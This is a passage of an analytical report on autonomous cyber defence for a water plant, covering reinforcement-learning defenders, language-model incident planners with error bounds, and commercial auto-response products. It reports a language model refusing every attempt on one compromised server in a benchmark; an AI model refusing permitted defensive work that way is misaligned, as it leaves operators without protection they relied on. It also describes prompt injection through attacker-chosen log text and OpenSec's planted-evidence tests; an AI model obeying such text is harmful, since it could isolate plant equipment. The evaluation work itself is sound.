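| Average result | Trained on clean-network reward | Trained on standard CAGE score |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines in the worst 5 percent of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
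| Impacts on the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the operational server per episode | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise servers per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Restorations per episode | 66 | 86 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce more effective defenders with lower-risk policies. In MiniCAGE, the clean-network reward gave a slightly better average than the standard score, but its worst cases were worse, its results varied more between training runs, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. The claim about risk is well supported in Yawning Titan but not in MiniCAGE, the more realistic simulator.

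The researchers suggest that better tuning might fix this, since they mostly used default training settings. They also point out that the standard score produced a strange defence, which repeatedly let the attacker gain control of enterprise servers, and even of the operational server, but nearly always intervened before an impact. They consider this untenable on a real network, and it would be risky if a real attacker could do harm from those servers in ways the simulator does not model. If the operational server controlled chlorine dosing, though, a plant might still prefer 0.03 impacts per episode to 0.28. The better policy depends on which machines matter and what an attacker can do from each.

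Both policies restored machines far too often for a plant. Even the clean-network policy restored a machine in about two steps out of three. The policy trained on the standard score lost about 99 points per episode, 86 of them for its 86 restorations. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, policies trained on the clean-network reward restored a machine at every step. That reward did not penalise restorations, so this was the best possible policy in the simulator, but it would be unusable for an engineering workstation.

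### What the simulated network leaves out

Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and government discussed how to build better training environments in November 2025. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) turns their advice into guidelines and identifies specific reasons why a policy may fail outside its simulator. The paper is expert opinion rather than an experiment, and its recommendation of sparse rewards rests on studies by some of the same researchers.

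Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between simulated and real machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning the environment into observations, actions, steps and rewards that a learning program can use. A perfect copy of the water plant's network would close the virtualisation gap, but a modelling gap would remain if, for instance, the defender could act only once a minute.

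Some simulators give the defender what workshop participants called "magic" observations, such as a bit indicating that a machine is compromised. A real defender has only logs and alerts, which may be wrong. A policy that learned to rely on such a bit has never been trained on false alarms, so its false-action rate in the simulator is a poor guide to its rate on a real network.

Most simulators also simplify turn-taking by having the attacker and defender alternate in a fixed order, but a real attacker can act twice before the defender responds. Bates and colleagues tested this in Yawning Titan with an order that allowed double moves. Policies trained on the clean-network reward lost an average of 0.9 machines when the attacker always moved first and 6.9 under the new order. For policies trained on the detailed reward with action penalties, the average rose from 5.7 to 13.2. On 50 machines,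 the best clean-network policy still lost fewer than one machine, but the average over all 25 training runs was 27. Bates and colleagues had trained these policies under the new order, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the higher losses.

Hicks and colleagues also recommend simulating ordinary users, because a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks by disrupting everyone's work. For the water plant, it is even more important to include periods without attacks, because the plant is free of serious attacks nearly all the time. Bates and colleagues' tests had an active attacker in every episode, so they could not measure false actions in normal operation. If each step lasted a minute and a policy restored a healthy machine in only one of every 1,000 steps without an attack, it would do so more than 500 times a year.

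A policy trained under constant attack has in effect learned a very high base rate of attack. An engineer can lower the prior probability of attack in a Bayesian controller, but a neural network has no such number to adjust, so its developers would have to retrain it on mostly quiet episodes. Attacks in those episodes would need to be rare enough to resemble conditions at the plant but common enough for the network to learn from them.

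Hicks and colleagues also recommend attackers that vary their strategy or learn alongside the defender, because policies trained against one fixed script tend to be brittle. They advise checking a fast simulator against an emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines. The developers of Cyberwheel, a newer environment, moved away from CAGE 2's version of CybORG partly because its network layout was hard to change, its attackers were inadequate and it had no emulator.

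### Changing a defender's priorities after training

An operator's priorities can change during an incident, and retraining a policy takes time. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) tested a way to adjust an already trained policy. They used a version of CAGE 2 with 16 machines, including a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server. They left these three servers out of the score to see how a defender trained on that score would behave.

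The PPO defender ignored the three servers. Against an attacker that targeted them, it scored far better than a defender that only monitored the network (−588 against −3,199 points), but damage to the servers was the same in both cases, 0.61 on the researchers' scale. Someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the network was well defended.

Policy shaping combines the trained policy with a second one that favours actions protecting chosen servers:

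new probability = (1 − α) × trained policy's probability + α × protective policy's probability.

If the trained policy gives restoring the authentication server a 4 percent chance and the protective policy gives it 60 percent, setting α to 0.5 makes the chance 32 percent. In the adaptive version, α is 1 while the defender observes an attack affecting a chosen server and 0 otherwise, and no retraining is needed.

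For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues also retrained defenders with a bonus for protecting the servers. They trained five policies for each method and tested them over 100 episodes. The next table shows results for the goal of keeping all three kinds of server available. The larger network had 46 machines and nine such servers. Its episodes were twice as long, so scores are comparable only within each network.

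| Defender | Score, 16 machines | Server damage, 16 machines | Score, 46 machines | Server damage, 46 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | −3,199 | 0.61 | −8,343 | 0.56 |
| Trained on the score | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,974 | 0.48 |
| Adaptive shaping | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 | 0.08 |

On the small network, retraining was better on both measures. On the larger one, the retrained defender mostly failed to learn to protect the servers. Adaptive shaping still protected them, but it scored worse than a defender that took no defensive action, possibly because it concentrated on the servers while the attacker moved freely through the rest of the network. This trade-off was much milder when the goal covered only some of the servers. Mujtaba and colleagues nonetheless present adaptive shaping as a balanced and practical solution.

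Adaptive shaping also reacts late, because it changes α only after an attack has affected a server, and the defender learns of this one step later. If that first effect is a changed dosing program, the response comes too late and the attack counts as missed. The researchers suggest acting on earlier signs, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

### Unfamiliar attackers and networks

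Mujtaba and colleagues also tested their defenders against B-line attackers, which went straight for the three servers and had not appeared in training. On the small network, adaptive shaping kept server damage between 0.13 and 0.17, compared with 0.63 to 0.83 for the defender trained only on the score. Defenders retrained with the large bonus did best, at 0.01 or less. So learned defences can work against an unfamiliar attacker, at least one that chooses from the same simulated moves in a different order, though an attacker with a new technique would be a harder test.

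Training a defender for one threat can also make it worse against another. When the attacker ignored the three servers and targeted the operational server, the defender that had been retrained to protect all three kinds of server scored −955. The original defender scored −729, and adaptive shaping scored −724.

The researchers trained new policies for each network size, so these experiments did not test how defenders perform on an unfamiliar network. In early results from the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, defenders trained on one network of nine machines won 93.5 percent of episodes on a different network of nine, compared with 94.4 percent for defenders trained there. The transferred defenders won 88.4 percent on a network of 50 machines. Changing the layout made little difference, but the larger network raised the failure rate from about 6 to nearly 12 percent.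 The programme treated these figures as indicative, and all the networks were simulated. Another ARCD project found that defenders did better on unseen networks after training on 20 layouts than after training on one or five.

There is less evidence from physical equipment. In an ARCD trial, a defender trained in simulation protected a test rig of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. It blocked specific connections at several stages of a real attack, and the project team judged its actions suitable. The trial shows that a learned policy can control real equipment, but it gives almost no information about failure rates. Frazer-Nash (2025), the engineering consultancy that leads development of the programme's defenders, also reports a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military industrial control system. That system is closer to the water plant than CAGE 2 is, but a demonstration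 gives little information about failure rates either.

Developers can reduce the gap by designing the simulator around real tools from the start. In the CAESAR environment (Frazer-Nash, 2024), the defender acts through Elastic, a commercial security program, and the attacker uses Cobalt Strike, a tool for realistic attack exercises. A policy trained there learns to choose actions that real software can carry out. Its developers still have to show that the alerts and users in training resemble those in the plant.

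### How the UK programme tests its defenders

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funds ARCD. The programme aims for "Full Auto" cyber defence of military platforms, according to Frazer-Nash's newsletter *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025), though the newsletter also describes several of its products as ready to support human defenders. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, Frazer-Nash provides the defenders, while QinetiQ, a defence technology company, evaluates them and provides the environments for training and testing. Independent evaluators have less reason to overlook a bad result, but when training and testing use the same simulator, a mistake in it can affect both.

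QinetiQ developed a six-phase process for repeatedly identifying, estimating and updating the main risks of using a defender. Evaluators judge the results by mission success criteria, which measure whether the network's users could still do what they needed to. These criteria avoid some of the problems with CAGE's points. For the water plant, a similar criterion might be that engineers can change a controller's program within five minutes and chlorine stays within its limits throughout.

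The evaluators first measure mission performance with neither attacks nor a defender. They then add attacks and compare the damage with and without the defender. They also run the defender without attacks to measure the harm its false actions do. The CAGE experiments described above lack this last test, which is probably the most important one for a plant that is rarely attacked. The attack-free runs have to be long, about 30 simulated years to test the water plant's limit of one harmful false action in ten years.

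In a demonstration project, QinetiQ tested several defenders in PrimAITE, a simulator based on a military communications network, with two kinds of attacker and various users. It then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and real hardware. The evaluators found that differences between the two environments affected the defender, and concluded that more varied training could make future defenders more robust. QinetiQ's account does not include a figure for how much performance fell. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that the transfer had some success but required a lot of engineering work.

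The size of that drop would be one of the most useful numbers for an operator. If a defender missed 1 percent of attacks in PrimAITE and 3 percent in PalisAIDE, an operator would have some reason to expect a higher miss rate in service, although one comparison could not show how much higher. QinetiQ lists acceptance frameworks among the remaining work, so the programme can compare defenders but has not yet settled how good one must be before it may act on its own.

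## Language-model planners with a proven error bound

A defender trained by reinforcement learning can take only the actions built into its simulator, such as the 145 in CAGE 2. A language model can read the logs of an unfamiliar attack and propose any action it can describe, but some of its proposals will sound sensible and achieve nothing. Kim Hammar, Tansu Alpcan and Emil Lupu built two planners that filter out such proposals and proved bounds on how often the filters fail. These bounds rest on assumptions that a new kind of attack can break, and it would take thousands of checked examples to support the error rates a water plant needs.

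### Simulating the recovery from each candidate action

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) tracks a recovery with six yes-or-no conditions: whether responders have contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system against a repeat, and restored services. Recovery time is the number of actions until all six hold.

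At each step, the planner uses a language model to generate several candidate actions. For each candidate, the same model predicts the resulting conditions and generates the next action, repeating this until it predicts a full recovery. The planner runs each simulation a few times and picks the candidate with the shortest average recovery. Suppose that after the 02:40 login at the water plant, one candidate is to cut off the workstation and another is to patch a web server that the plant does not have. The patch would achieve nothing, so its simulated recovery should take longer.

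The model has 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the full DeepSeek-R1 model. Hammar and colleagues trained it further on 68,000 worked examples. They built 500 of these from attacks on their own test network and had two larger models, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3, generate the rest. The planner also looks up published information about vulnerabilities named in the logs, which helps it respond to those discovered after its training.

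An action counts as a hallucination if it makes no difference to the expected recovery time. Let J(s) be the expected number of further actions from state s, and s′ the state after the action. The action is a hallucination if

J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0.

This definition, read strictly, leaves out harmful actions. If wiping a healthy server adds four steps to the recovery, the difference is −4 rather than 0. The later paper corrects this by including every action that does not reduce the expected remaining time.

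Both definitions measure progress in steps and leave out physical harm. In the paper's ransomware example, the correct plan includes unplugging the infected server and later wiping its disk, and each counts as one action. Disconnecting the engineering workstation halfway through a program download could count as an effective action and still leave a controller without a working program.

### When the simulations filter out bad actions

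The same model proposes the actions and judges them, so the filter is only as good as its predictions. Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner will pick a useful action if at least one candidate is useful, it runs enough simulations, and

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1).

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time from any useful action. ‖J‖ is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and ‖J̃‖ is the longest that the model predicts. The prediction error η is the worst-case sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the possible next states.

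The proof first shows that the model's estimate of recovery time after any action is wrong by at most η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1). A useless action can therefore look better than a useful one only if the true gap between them is no more than twice that bound.

This condition is strict. If the longest recovery takes 13 actions, both in reality and in the model's predictions, and every useful action shortens recovery by at least one action, then η must be below 1/(2 × 13 × 14), or about 0.0027. A model that predicts a 95 percent chance of containment when the true chance is 94 percent already exceeds this limit, with an η of 0.02. The condition must hold for every state and every action the model could generate. The expected recovery time must also be finite, and it is infinite if some recoveries never succeed.

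The planner may still filter well when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In that case, the evidence for the planner's reliability comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

### What the error bound demands

No filter can help if every candidate is a hallucination. To limit that risk, Hammar and colleagues sample L actions from the model and check by hand what share of them, h̄, are hallucinations. The true probability h may be higher. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent trials, limits the chance that it is higher by ε or more:

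P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²L).

To know h to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 99 percent confidence, a tester needs exp(−2ε²L) to be 0.01, which gives L = ln(100)/(2 × 0.01²), or 23,026 checked actions. At five minutes each, that is about 48 working weeks. But if a tester finds no hallucinations in 459 actions, the formula for failure-free tests puts the true rate below 1 percent with the same confidence.

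Hoeffding's inequality needs so many samples because it has to hold for any error rate, including rates near 50 percent, where results vary most. An exact calculation needs fewer because results vary less when the error rate is near zero. Even with an observed error rate of 5 percent, it would need only about 3,000 samples for the same margin.

The experiment used 30 actions. At 99 percent confidence, that makes ε about 0.28, so the bound on h would be about 28 percent even if all of them had been useful.

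The planner generates several candidates, however, and if each has probability h of being a hallucination, the chance that all N are hallucinations is hᴺ. With three candidates, a 28 percent chance falls to 2.2 percent. This assumes that the candidates err independently. The model samples them separately, but from the same logs, and some logs are much more misleading than others, so the candidates' errors are likely to be correlated.

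Suppose the model hallucinates 10 percent of the time on average. If the rate is the same for every incident, all three candidates are wrong in 0.1 percent of incidents. If the rate is 73 percent for a tenth of incidents and 3 percent for the rest, the average is still 10 percent, but all three are wrong in 3.9 percent of incidents. If the model always hallucinates on a tenth of incidents and never on the rest, all three are wrong in 10 percent of incidents, so extra candidates add no protection.

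In the experiment, the hallucination rate stayed below the theoretical bound, but it fell roughly linearly as the number of candidates grew, whereas the bound falls exponentially. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the conditions for filtering did not fully hold, and note that they ran only three simulations per candidate. Shared errors may also have contributed.

### Results on 25 recorded incidents

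Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on logs of 25 incidents from four public datasets, along with five false alarms. The incidents included ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, web attacks and multi-stage intrusions on Windows and Linux machines. The table gives averages over five runs and includes results with parts of the planner removed.

| System | Recovery time (actions) | Failed recoveries |
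|---|---|---|
| Planner | 13.46 | 3.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 4.48% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.21% |
| Planner without retrieved information | 14.68 | 4.13% |
| Planner without simulated recoveries | 20.87 | 7.75% |
| Planner without extra training | 25.68 | 12.64% |

Removing the simulations more than doubles the planner's failure rate. The planner's recovery time is much shorter than Gemini 2.5's, but their failure rates differ by less than the variation between runs. Hammar and colleagues also compared the planner with PPO on two simulated networks, one of them CAGE 2, and found similar recovery times and failure rates. Unlike the planner, PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident.

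The column that the paper labels as the percentage of ineffective actions may be a count, because its values are about 5 lower than the recovery time in nearly every row. If so, 8.4 of the planner's 13.46 steps were ineffective.

Twenty-five incidents are too few to show that the failure rate is low. Even with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound would be 11 percent, and repeating the same incidents with new random seeds does little to lower it. The test set is also not entirely separate from the training data, because at least three exploits in one of the four datasets appear among the attacks that Hammar and colleagues used to build their first 500 examples. They give no separate result for the five false alarms, which matter most to a plant that is rarely attacked. The models in the comparison are out of date, as OpenAI and Google have since released several newer generations.

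### Abstaining when the predictions disagree

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, give the planner the option not to act. The model again proposes N candidates and predicts the remaining recovery time T after each. The planner then calculates how closely the predictions agree:

λ = exp[−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²].

T̄ is the average of the predictions, and β sets how quickly disagreement among them lowers the score λ. If all predictions are equal, λ is 1. If λ is above a threshold γ, the planner picks the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains, gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, adds the feedback to the model's instructions and tries again.

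The experiments used three candidates, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, which make the planner cautious. It would abstain on predictions of 10, 11 and 12 actions, where λ is 0.55, and on predictions of 10, 10 and 11, where λ is 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, it acts only when all three are the same.

But λ compares only the predicted times, not the actions, so three contradictory actions with the same predicted time get a perfect score. Three copies of the same mistake also get a perfect score.

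Hammar and colleagues choose γ using conformal abstention. They collect n cases in which the planner's preferred action is a hallucination, and calculate λ for each. Let κ be the largest acceptable chance of acting on such a case. They sort the λ values in ascending order and set γ to the value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 100 cases and κ = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th value. If a new hallucination comes from the same source as the 100 old ones, then by symmetry its λ is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the combined order. Only five of those places are above the 96th value, so the planner acts on the hallucination with a probability of at most 5/101, just under 5 percent. The bound holds however well λ detects hallucinations. If λ is a poor detector, the threshold rises and the planner abstains more often.

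### How many calibration cases a strict limit needs

For κ = 0.001, the position is ⌈0.999(n + 1)⌉. With 998 cases, this is 999, but there is no 999th value, so the threshold is infinite and the planner always abstains. It needs at least 999 cases to act, and with exactly 999 it can act only when λ is higher than in all of them. In general, the planner always abstains if κ is below 1/(n + 1).

Even 999 cases give a weaker assurance than a confidence bound. The theorem limits the average error rate over all the calibration sets a tester might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. With 999 cases, there is a 37 percent chance that the planner acts on more than 0.1 percent of hallucinations. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 2,995 cases, the same number of clean tests that a SIL 3 shutdown system needs.

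| Limit κ | Fewest cases that allow any action | Fewest cases for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These cases are all hallucinations, which a tester has to find by checking the model's preferred actions. If 6 percent of those actions are hallucinations, finding 999 means checking about 16,650 actions, and a model that hallucinates less often would require more checks.

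More data may not be enough. If 1 percent of hallucinations have perfect agreement, no threshold below 1 can reject them. The planner can then meet a 0.1 percent limit only by never acting.

### What the limit covers

The theorem limits the chance that the planner acts when its preferred action is a hallucination. An operator probably cares more about the chance that an action the planner has taken is a hallucination. As with Axelsson's alarms, the two probabilities can differ greatly, depending on how often the model hallucinates. The next table assumes that the planner acts on exactly 5 percent of hallucinations.

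| Preferred actions that are hallucinations | Chance of acting on a useful one | Actions taken that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% |

The theorem holds in all three rows. The last row could describe a new kind of attack that the model rarely analyses correctly, in which most of the planner's actions are useless or harmful.

The limit also applies to only one attempt, whereas the planner keeps trying until it acts. If every attempt produces a hallucination with a 5 percent chance of getting through, and the feedback does not help, the planner has a 40 percent chance of acting on one within ten attempts. Useful feedback should make hallucinations rarer, but it also changes the model's instructions, so later attempts no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases.

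Hammar and colleagues prove separately that feedback eventually leads to a good action. They assume that the model proposes each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one given the evidence, and that the feedback is an unbiased measure of the time saved. The total time lost over K attempts is then at most proportional to √(|A| K ln K), where |A| is the number of possible actions. They set |A| to 10 when comparing this limit with their experiment, in which the losses levelled off after eight rounds of feedback. A model that can write any sentence has far more possible actions, so the limit is of little use to an operator estimating how long the process will take.

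### Results with abstention

On the same 25 incidents, the abstaining planner needed an average of 12.02 actions, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three frontier models. Removing abstention raised the hallucination rate from 2 to 6 percent. If errors were independent, a rate of 2 percent per action would still give a 12-action plan a 22 percent chance of containing at least one hallucination.

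Some of the planner's advantage in recovery time probably comes from the feedback. Whenever the planner abstained, it received a written explanation of why its preferred action would or would not work. The frontier models apparently received no such explanations.

The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary, so about half of its abstentions held back a useful action. No theorem in the paper limits how often this happens, and each such delay could cause the planner to miss a real attack.

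### Unfamiliar attacks and planted text

Both guarantees depend on the same-distribution assumption. Suppose a tester calibrates the abstaining planner on ransomware and password guessing, and an attacker then rewrites a dosing program with the engineers' own software. If the model mistakes this for routine maintenance every time, its predictions will agree and the planner will act on them. Retrieved information helps only if someone has already published a description of the attack. None of the four datasets consists of attacks on industrial controllers, so the published calibration would not apply to the water plant.

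An attacker can also mislead the model deliberately, through prompt injection. Logs contain text that attackers choose, such as usernames, web addresses and file names, and a language model may treat that text as an instruction. Suppose an attacker logs in with a username that reads like a note from the IT department asking staff to isolate the chlorine controller. If the model follows the note, it will probably influence all three candidates in the same way. The predictions may then agree more closely than usual, and a check for disagreement would allow the action. Hammar and colleagues did not test this.

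*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) did test it, with four other models. Each model investigated 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker stole a password and moved through a network, and could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. Barnes planted misleading text in the evidence and counted a violation when a model used a name or address from that text in an action. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions succeeded in 0 to 7 percent of cases, depending on the model, while text written to fit the incident succeeded in 15 to 25 percent.

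An attacker can try many wordings, so the actual rates could be higher. Even these rates are far too high for a defender that can isolate equipment in a plant.

### Acting on the wrong target

Barnes also measured false actions. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against something harmless.

| Model | Incidents with any containment action | Incidents with a wrong containment action | Average step of first action (of 15) |
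|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

The fastest model made the most mistakes, and the slowest made the fewest. Each model faced 40 incidents, so the rates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of about 29 to 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67 to 93 percent for GPT-5.2. The models had no filter like those of Hammar and colleagues. They took between 46 and 63 percent of containment actions before looking at trustworthy evidence about the target. A simple rule could block such actions.

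Every incident in Barnes's test involved a real attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026) also includes false alarms among its 794 test cases, which were built from 129 patterns of real incidents. The agent in that study recognised 97.1 percent of genuine attacks and rejected 73.4 percent of false alarms, which is within the range for human analysts. It is therefore about 3.7 times as likely to judge a real attack genuine as it is to judge a false alarm genuine. On Axelsson's network, that judgement would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 2 percent to about 7 percent. This could help an analyst decide which alarms to read first, but it adds little to the case for acting without an analyst.

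### Recoveries that leave the attacker in place

Language models can also declare a recovery complete too early. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud servers, together with alerts that covered only 30 to 40 percent of the attacker's actions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79.0 percent of the available points for finding problems and 65.7 percent for planning repairs. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 and 36.0 percent. No model found and fixed every problem on any server.

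The models usually proposed a correct first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but often left stolen passwords in use or a connection to the attacker open. They were worse at finding the mechanisms that let an attacker return after a reboot than at finding malicious programs and files. Three language models graded the answers, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the models tested, so small differences between models mean little. The incomplete repairs were consistent across all 23 models.

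This weakness affects both planners because each uses a language model to predict progress. If the model wrongly predicts that the attacker has been evicted, every simulated recovery ends too soon, and the predictions can still agree perfectly. In *STAIR*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also argue that tracking completed stages is not enough, because it does not record which machines, files and accounts the attacker can still use. Their system keeps a map of these and updates it after every action.

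### When nobody can answer

Hammar and colleagues present both planners as decision support. They advise having a person check the first planner's actions before execution in most cases. The second planner is designed to request help whenever it abstains, but nobody would respond in an unstaffed water plant at 02:40.

A digital twin could provide feedback automatically, but only about effects it reproduces. The planner could keep trying without feedback, which gives each hallucination more chances to be accepted. It could do nothing, and the attack would continue. Or it could take a fallback action pre-approved by engineers, although the theorem does not cover the safety of that action.

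A model may also refuse to respond. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten servers, which was infected with a self-spreading malicious software package, apparently because its safeguards classified the request as dangerous. Its detection score of 79.0 percent, the highest in the tests, is an average over the other nine servers. Counting the refusal as zero would lower the score to 71.1 percent and move the model to eighth place. An operator with no staff on site should count it as zero, because an attack would be missed if the model refused to respond.

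Another substitute for a person is to check the result of each action. Jiang and colleagues built a system that carries out its own actions, compares the network before and after each one, and uses the results to choose the next. It scored 0.95 out of 1 for overall defence on test cases held back from a set of 44. On CAGE 4, where attackers and ordinary users were both active, it lost 28.8 percent fewer points than Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, running on the same model.

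Checking real effects avoids relying on the model's own predictions and can stop one mistake from leading to several more. However, it detects a wrong action only after the system has taken it. That is acceptable for a blocked web address that software can unblock in a second, but not for an interrupted program download. The test set is also small, and even 44 cases without a failure would leave a 95 percent upper bound of 6.6 percent on the failure rate.

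## Security products that act on their own: reported accuracy and two worldwide outages

Some commercial defences, including Microsoft Defender and Darktrace, already act without human approval. Microsoft and Darktrace publish figures on how well their products work, but leave out most of what an operator would need to estimate the rate of false actions. The figures also cannot show the risk of a faulty update spreading through security software that thousands of organisations share. Such updates caused worldwide outages at CrowdStrike in July 2024 and at Cloudflare in November 2025, with no attack involved.

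### What Microsoft Defender may do

Automatic attack disruption is a feature of Microsoft Defender, a set of security tools that monitors an organisation's computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from these sources into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and then contains them. Because it does not act on a single suspicious sign, its actions should be more accurate, unless the signals share an innocent cause, such as an engineer called in during the night.

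Defender can block communication with a suspicious device, limit what a suspicious account can do on protected machines, or disable the account. A newer action, still in preview, temporarily isolates a compromised device from most of the network but keeps it connected to the security services that staff need to investigate it. The preview covers only end-user workstations, according to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, and the water plant's engineering workstation might well count as one.

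An organisation can exclude particular users, devices and network addresses from automatic containment, though Microsoft advises against it because exclusions weaken the protection. If the plant excludes the engineering workstation, Defender cannot interrupt a program download, but it also cannot stop an attacker who has taken over that machine.

Security staff can undo every automatic action, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they do it. According to trackr.live, the main practical risk of a wrong isolation is that the user cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes, rather than that nobody ever notices the mistake.

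### What Darktrace may do

Darktrace, a British security company, sells a product called Autonomous Response, which relies on a model of what is normal for each device. Darktrace's white paper *Machine Learning* (2016) describes a "Bayesian framework" that combines many weak signs of unusual behaviour into one measure of how likely a device is to be compromised. The signs include which servers the device contacts, how much data it sends, when it is active and which login details it uses. The software also groups similar devices and compares each one with the rest of its group. More recently, Darktrace has listed Bayesian methods, including a classifier that tunes its other models, alongside several other techniques.

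A method can be Bayesian and still output inaccurate probabilities. Watching a healthy network shows how likely the evidence is in normal operation, but not how likely it is during an attack. A product that learns without labelled examples of attacks has to estimate the likelihood during an attack from assumptions or from experience elsewhere. Most customers would also see too few real attacks to check the product's calibration.

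The product can block one type of connection, restrict a device to its own normal behaviour or that of its peers, or cut the device off completely. Darktrace says customers can limit autonomous action to certain times, devices or events. The water plant could require approval during the day and let the software act alone at night, when nobody is on shift.

Many customers start by requiring a person to confirm each action, then switch to full autonomy within weeks. A trial that short can reveal a badly configured product but not a rare error. If the software proposes two actions a day for four weeks and staff agree with all 56, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of wrong actions is still about 5 percent. The trial would also miss anything that happens only once a year, such as a planned shutdown.

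### What a 99 percent claim leaves out

Microsoft states that Defender keeps a confidence level of at least 99 percent for containment actions, based on production data. By confidence it means the precision of its detectors, the share of their detections that are correct. The figure therefore does not measure errors per event examined, machine protected or hour of operation. Microsoft's description does not include the number of detections behind the figure.

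That number matters because showing 99 percent precision at 95 percent confidence takes 299 correct detections in a row. Microsoft reported that in an early trial the feature disrupted 38 attacks at 27 organisations, all of them business email compromise, in which criminals typically misuse a mailbox to obtain money. If those 38 had been its only actions, the upper bound on the share of false ones, at the same confidence, would have been 7.6 percent. Microsoft presumably has far more data now, so the 99 percent claim could be well supported, but outsiders cannot check it without the counts.

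Precision also depends on how often attacks occur, as Axelsson's base-rate calculation shows. A precision figure for all customers combined may be much too high for a customer that is rarely attacked. The next table assumes that a detector has 99 percent precision for the average customer and raises false alarms equally often for every customer.

| How often the customer is attacked | Precision for that customer |
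|---|---|
| As often as average | 99% |
| One-tenth as often | 91% |
| One-hundredth as often | 50% |
| One-thousandth as often | 9% |

Even 9 percent might be good enough for the water plant, which, on the invented costs used earlier, should cut off its workstation whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 1 percent. A detector that acts only when it is nearly certain may be too cautious for the plant and miss attacks that it should have stopped. Precision does not count missed attacks, so a product that acted once a year, and only on the most obvious ransomware, could have a precision of 100 percent.

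A correct detection can also lead to a wrong action. For example, Defender might recognise a real attack but disable an innocent person's account along with the attacker's. The language models in Barnes's tests often made this kind of mistake. Microsoft uses machine learning, data from its other products and human experts to decide which past detections were correct, but it is unclear how many errors this would catch. If the detector and the models that check it make the same mistake, only the experts or a customer's complaint would reveal it.

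Darktrace's published figures measure adoption and workload, and do not include a false-action rate. The company reports that 85 percent of its customers use detection and autonomous response together. It also reports that at one municipality in the western United States, the product responded to 58 percent of incidents by itself and saved 4,316 hours of staff time. A false action that nobody reviewed would count as time saved. BTW Media, a technology news site, concludes that the public evidence supports a lower workload for some customers but does not prove "uniformly low false positives".

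A more useful report would resemble the misoperation counts that NERC collects for protective relays. For each type of action, a vendor would publish the number taken, the number that staff reversed as mistaken, the time each reversal took and the resulting damage. It would also publish the number of protected devices and the attacks that customers discovered later. An operator could then convert precision into a yearly rate of false actions per device. For example, a product that protects a million devices and takes 10,000 actions a year at 99 percent precision takes 100 false actions a year, or one for every 10,000 devices. The operator would still need separate figures for industrial sites.

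An independent laboratory could measure false actions directly by running the products on a network with realistic users and no attacks, as QinetiQ's evaluators do with experimental defenders.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on each protected computer and can stop malicious software by itself. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can monitor and block almost anything, but an error can crash the whole computer.

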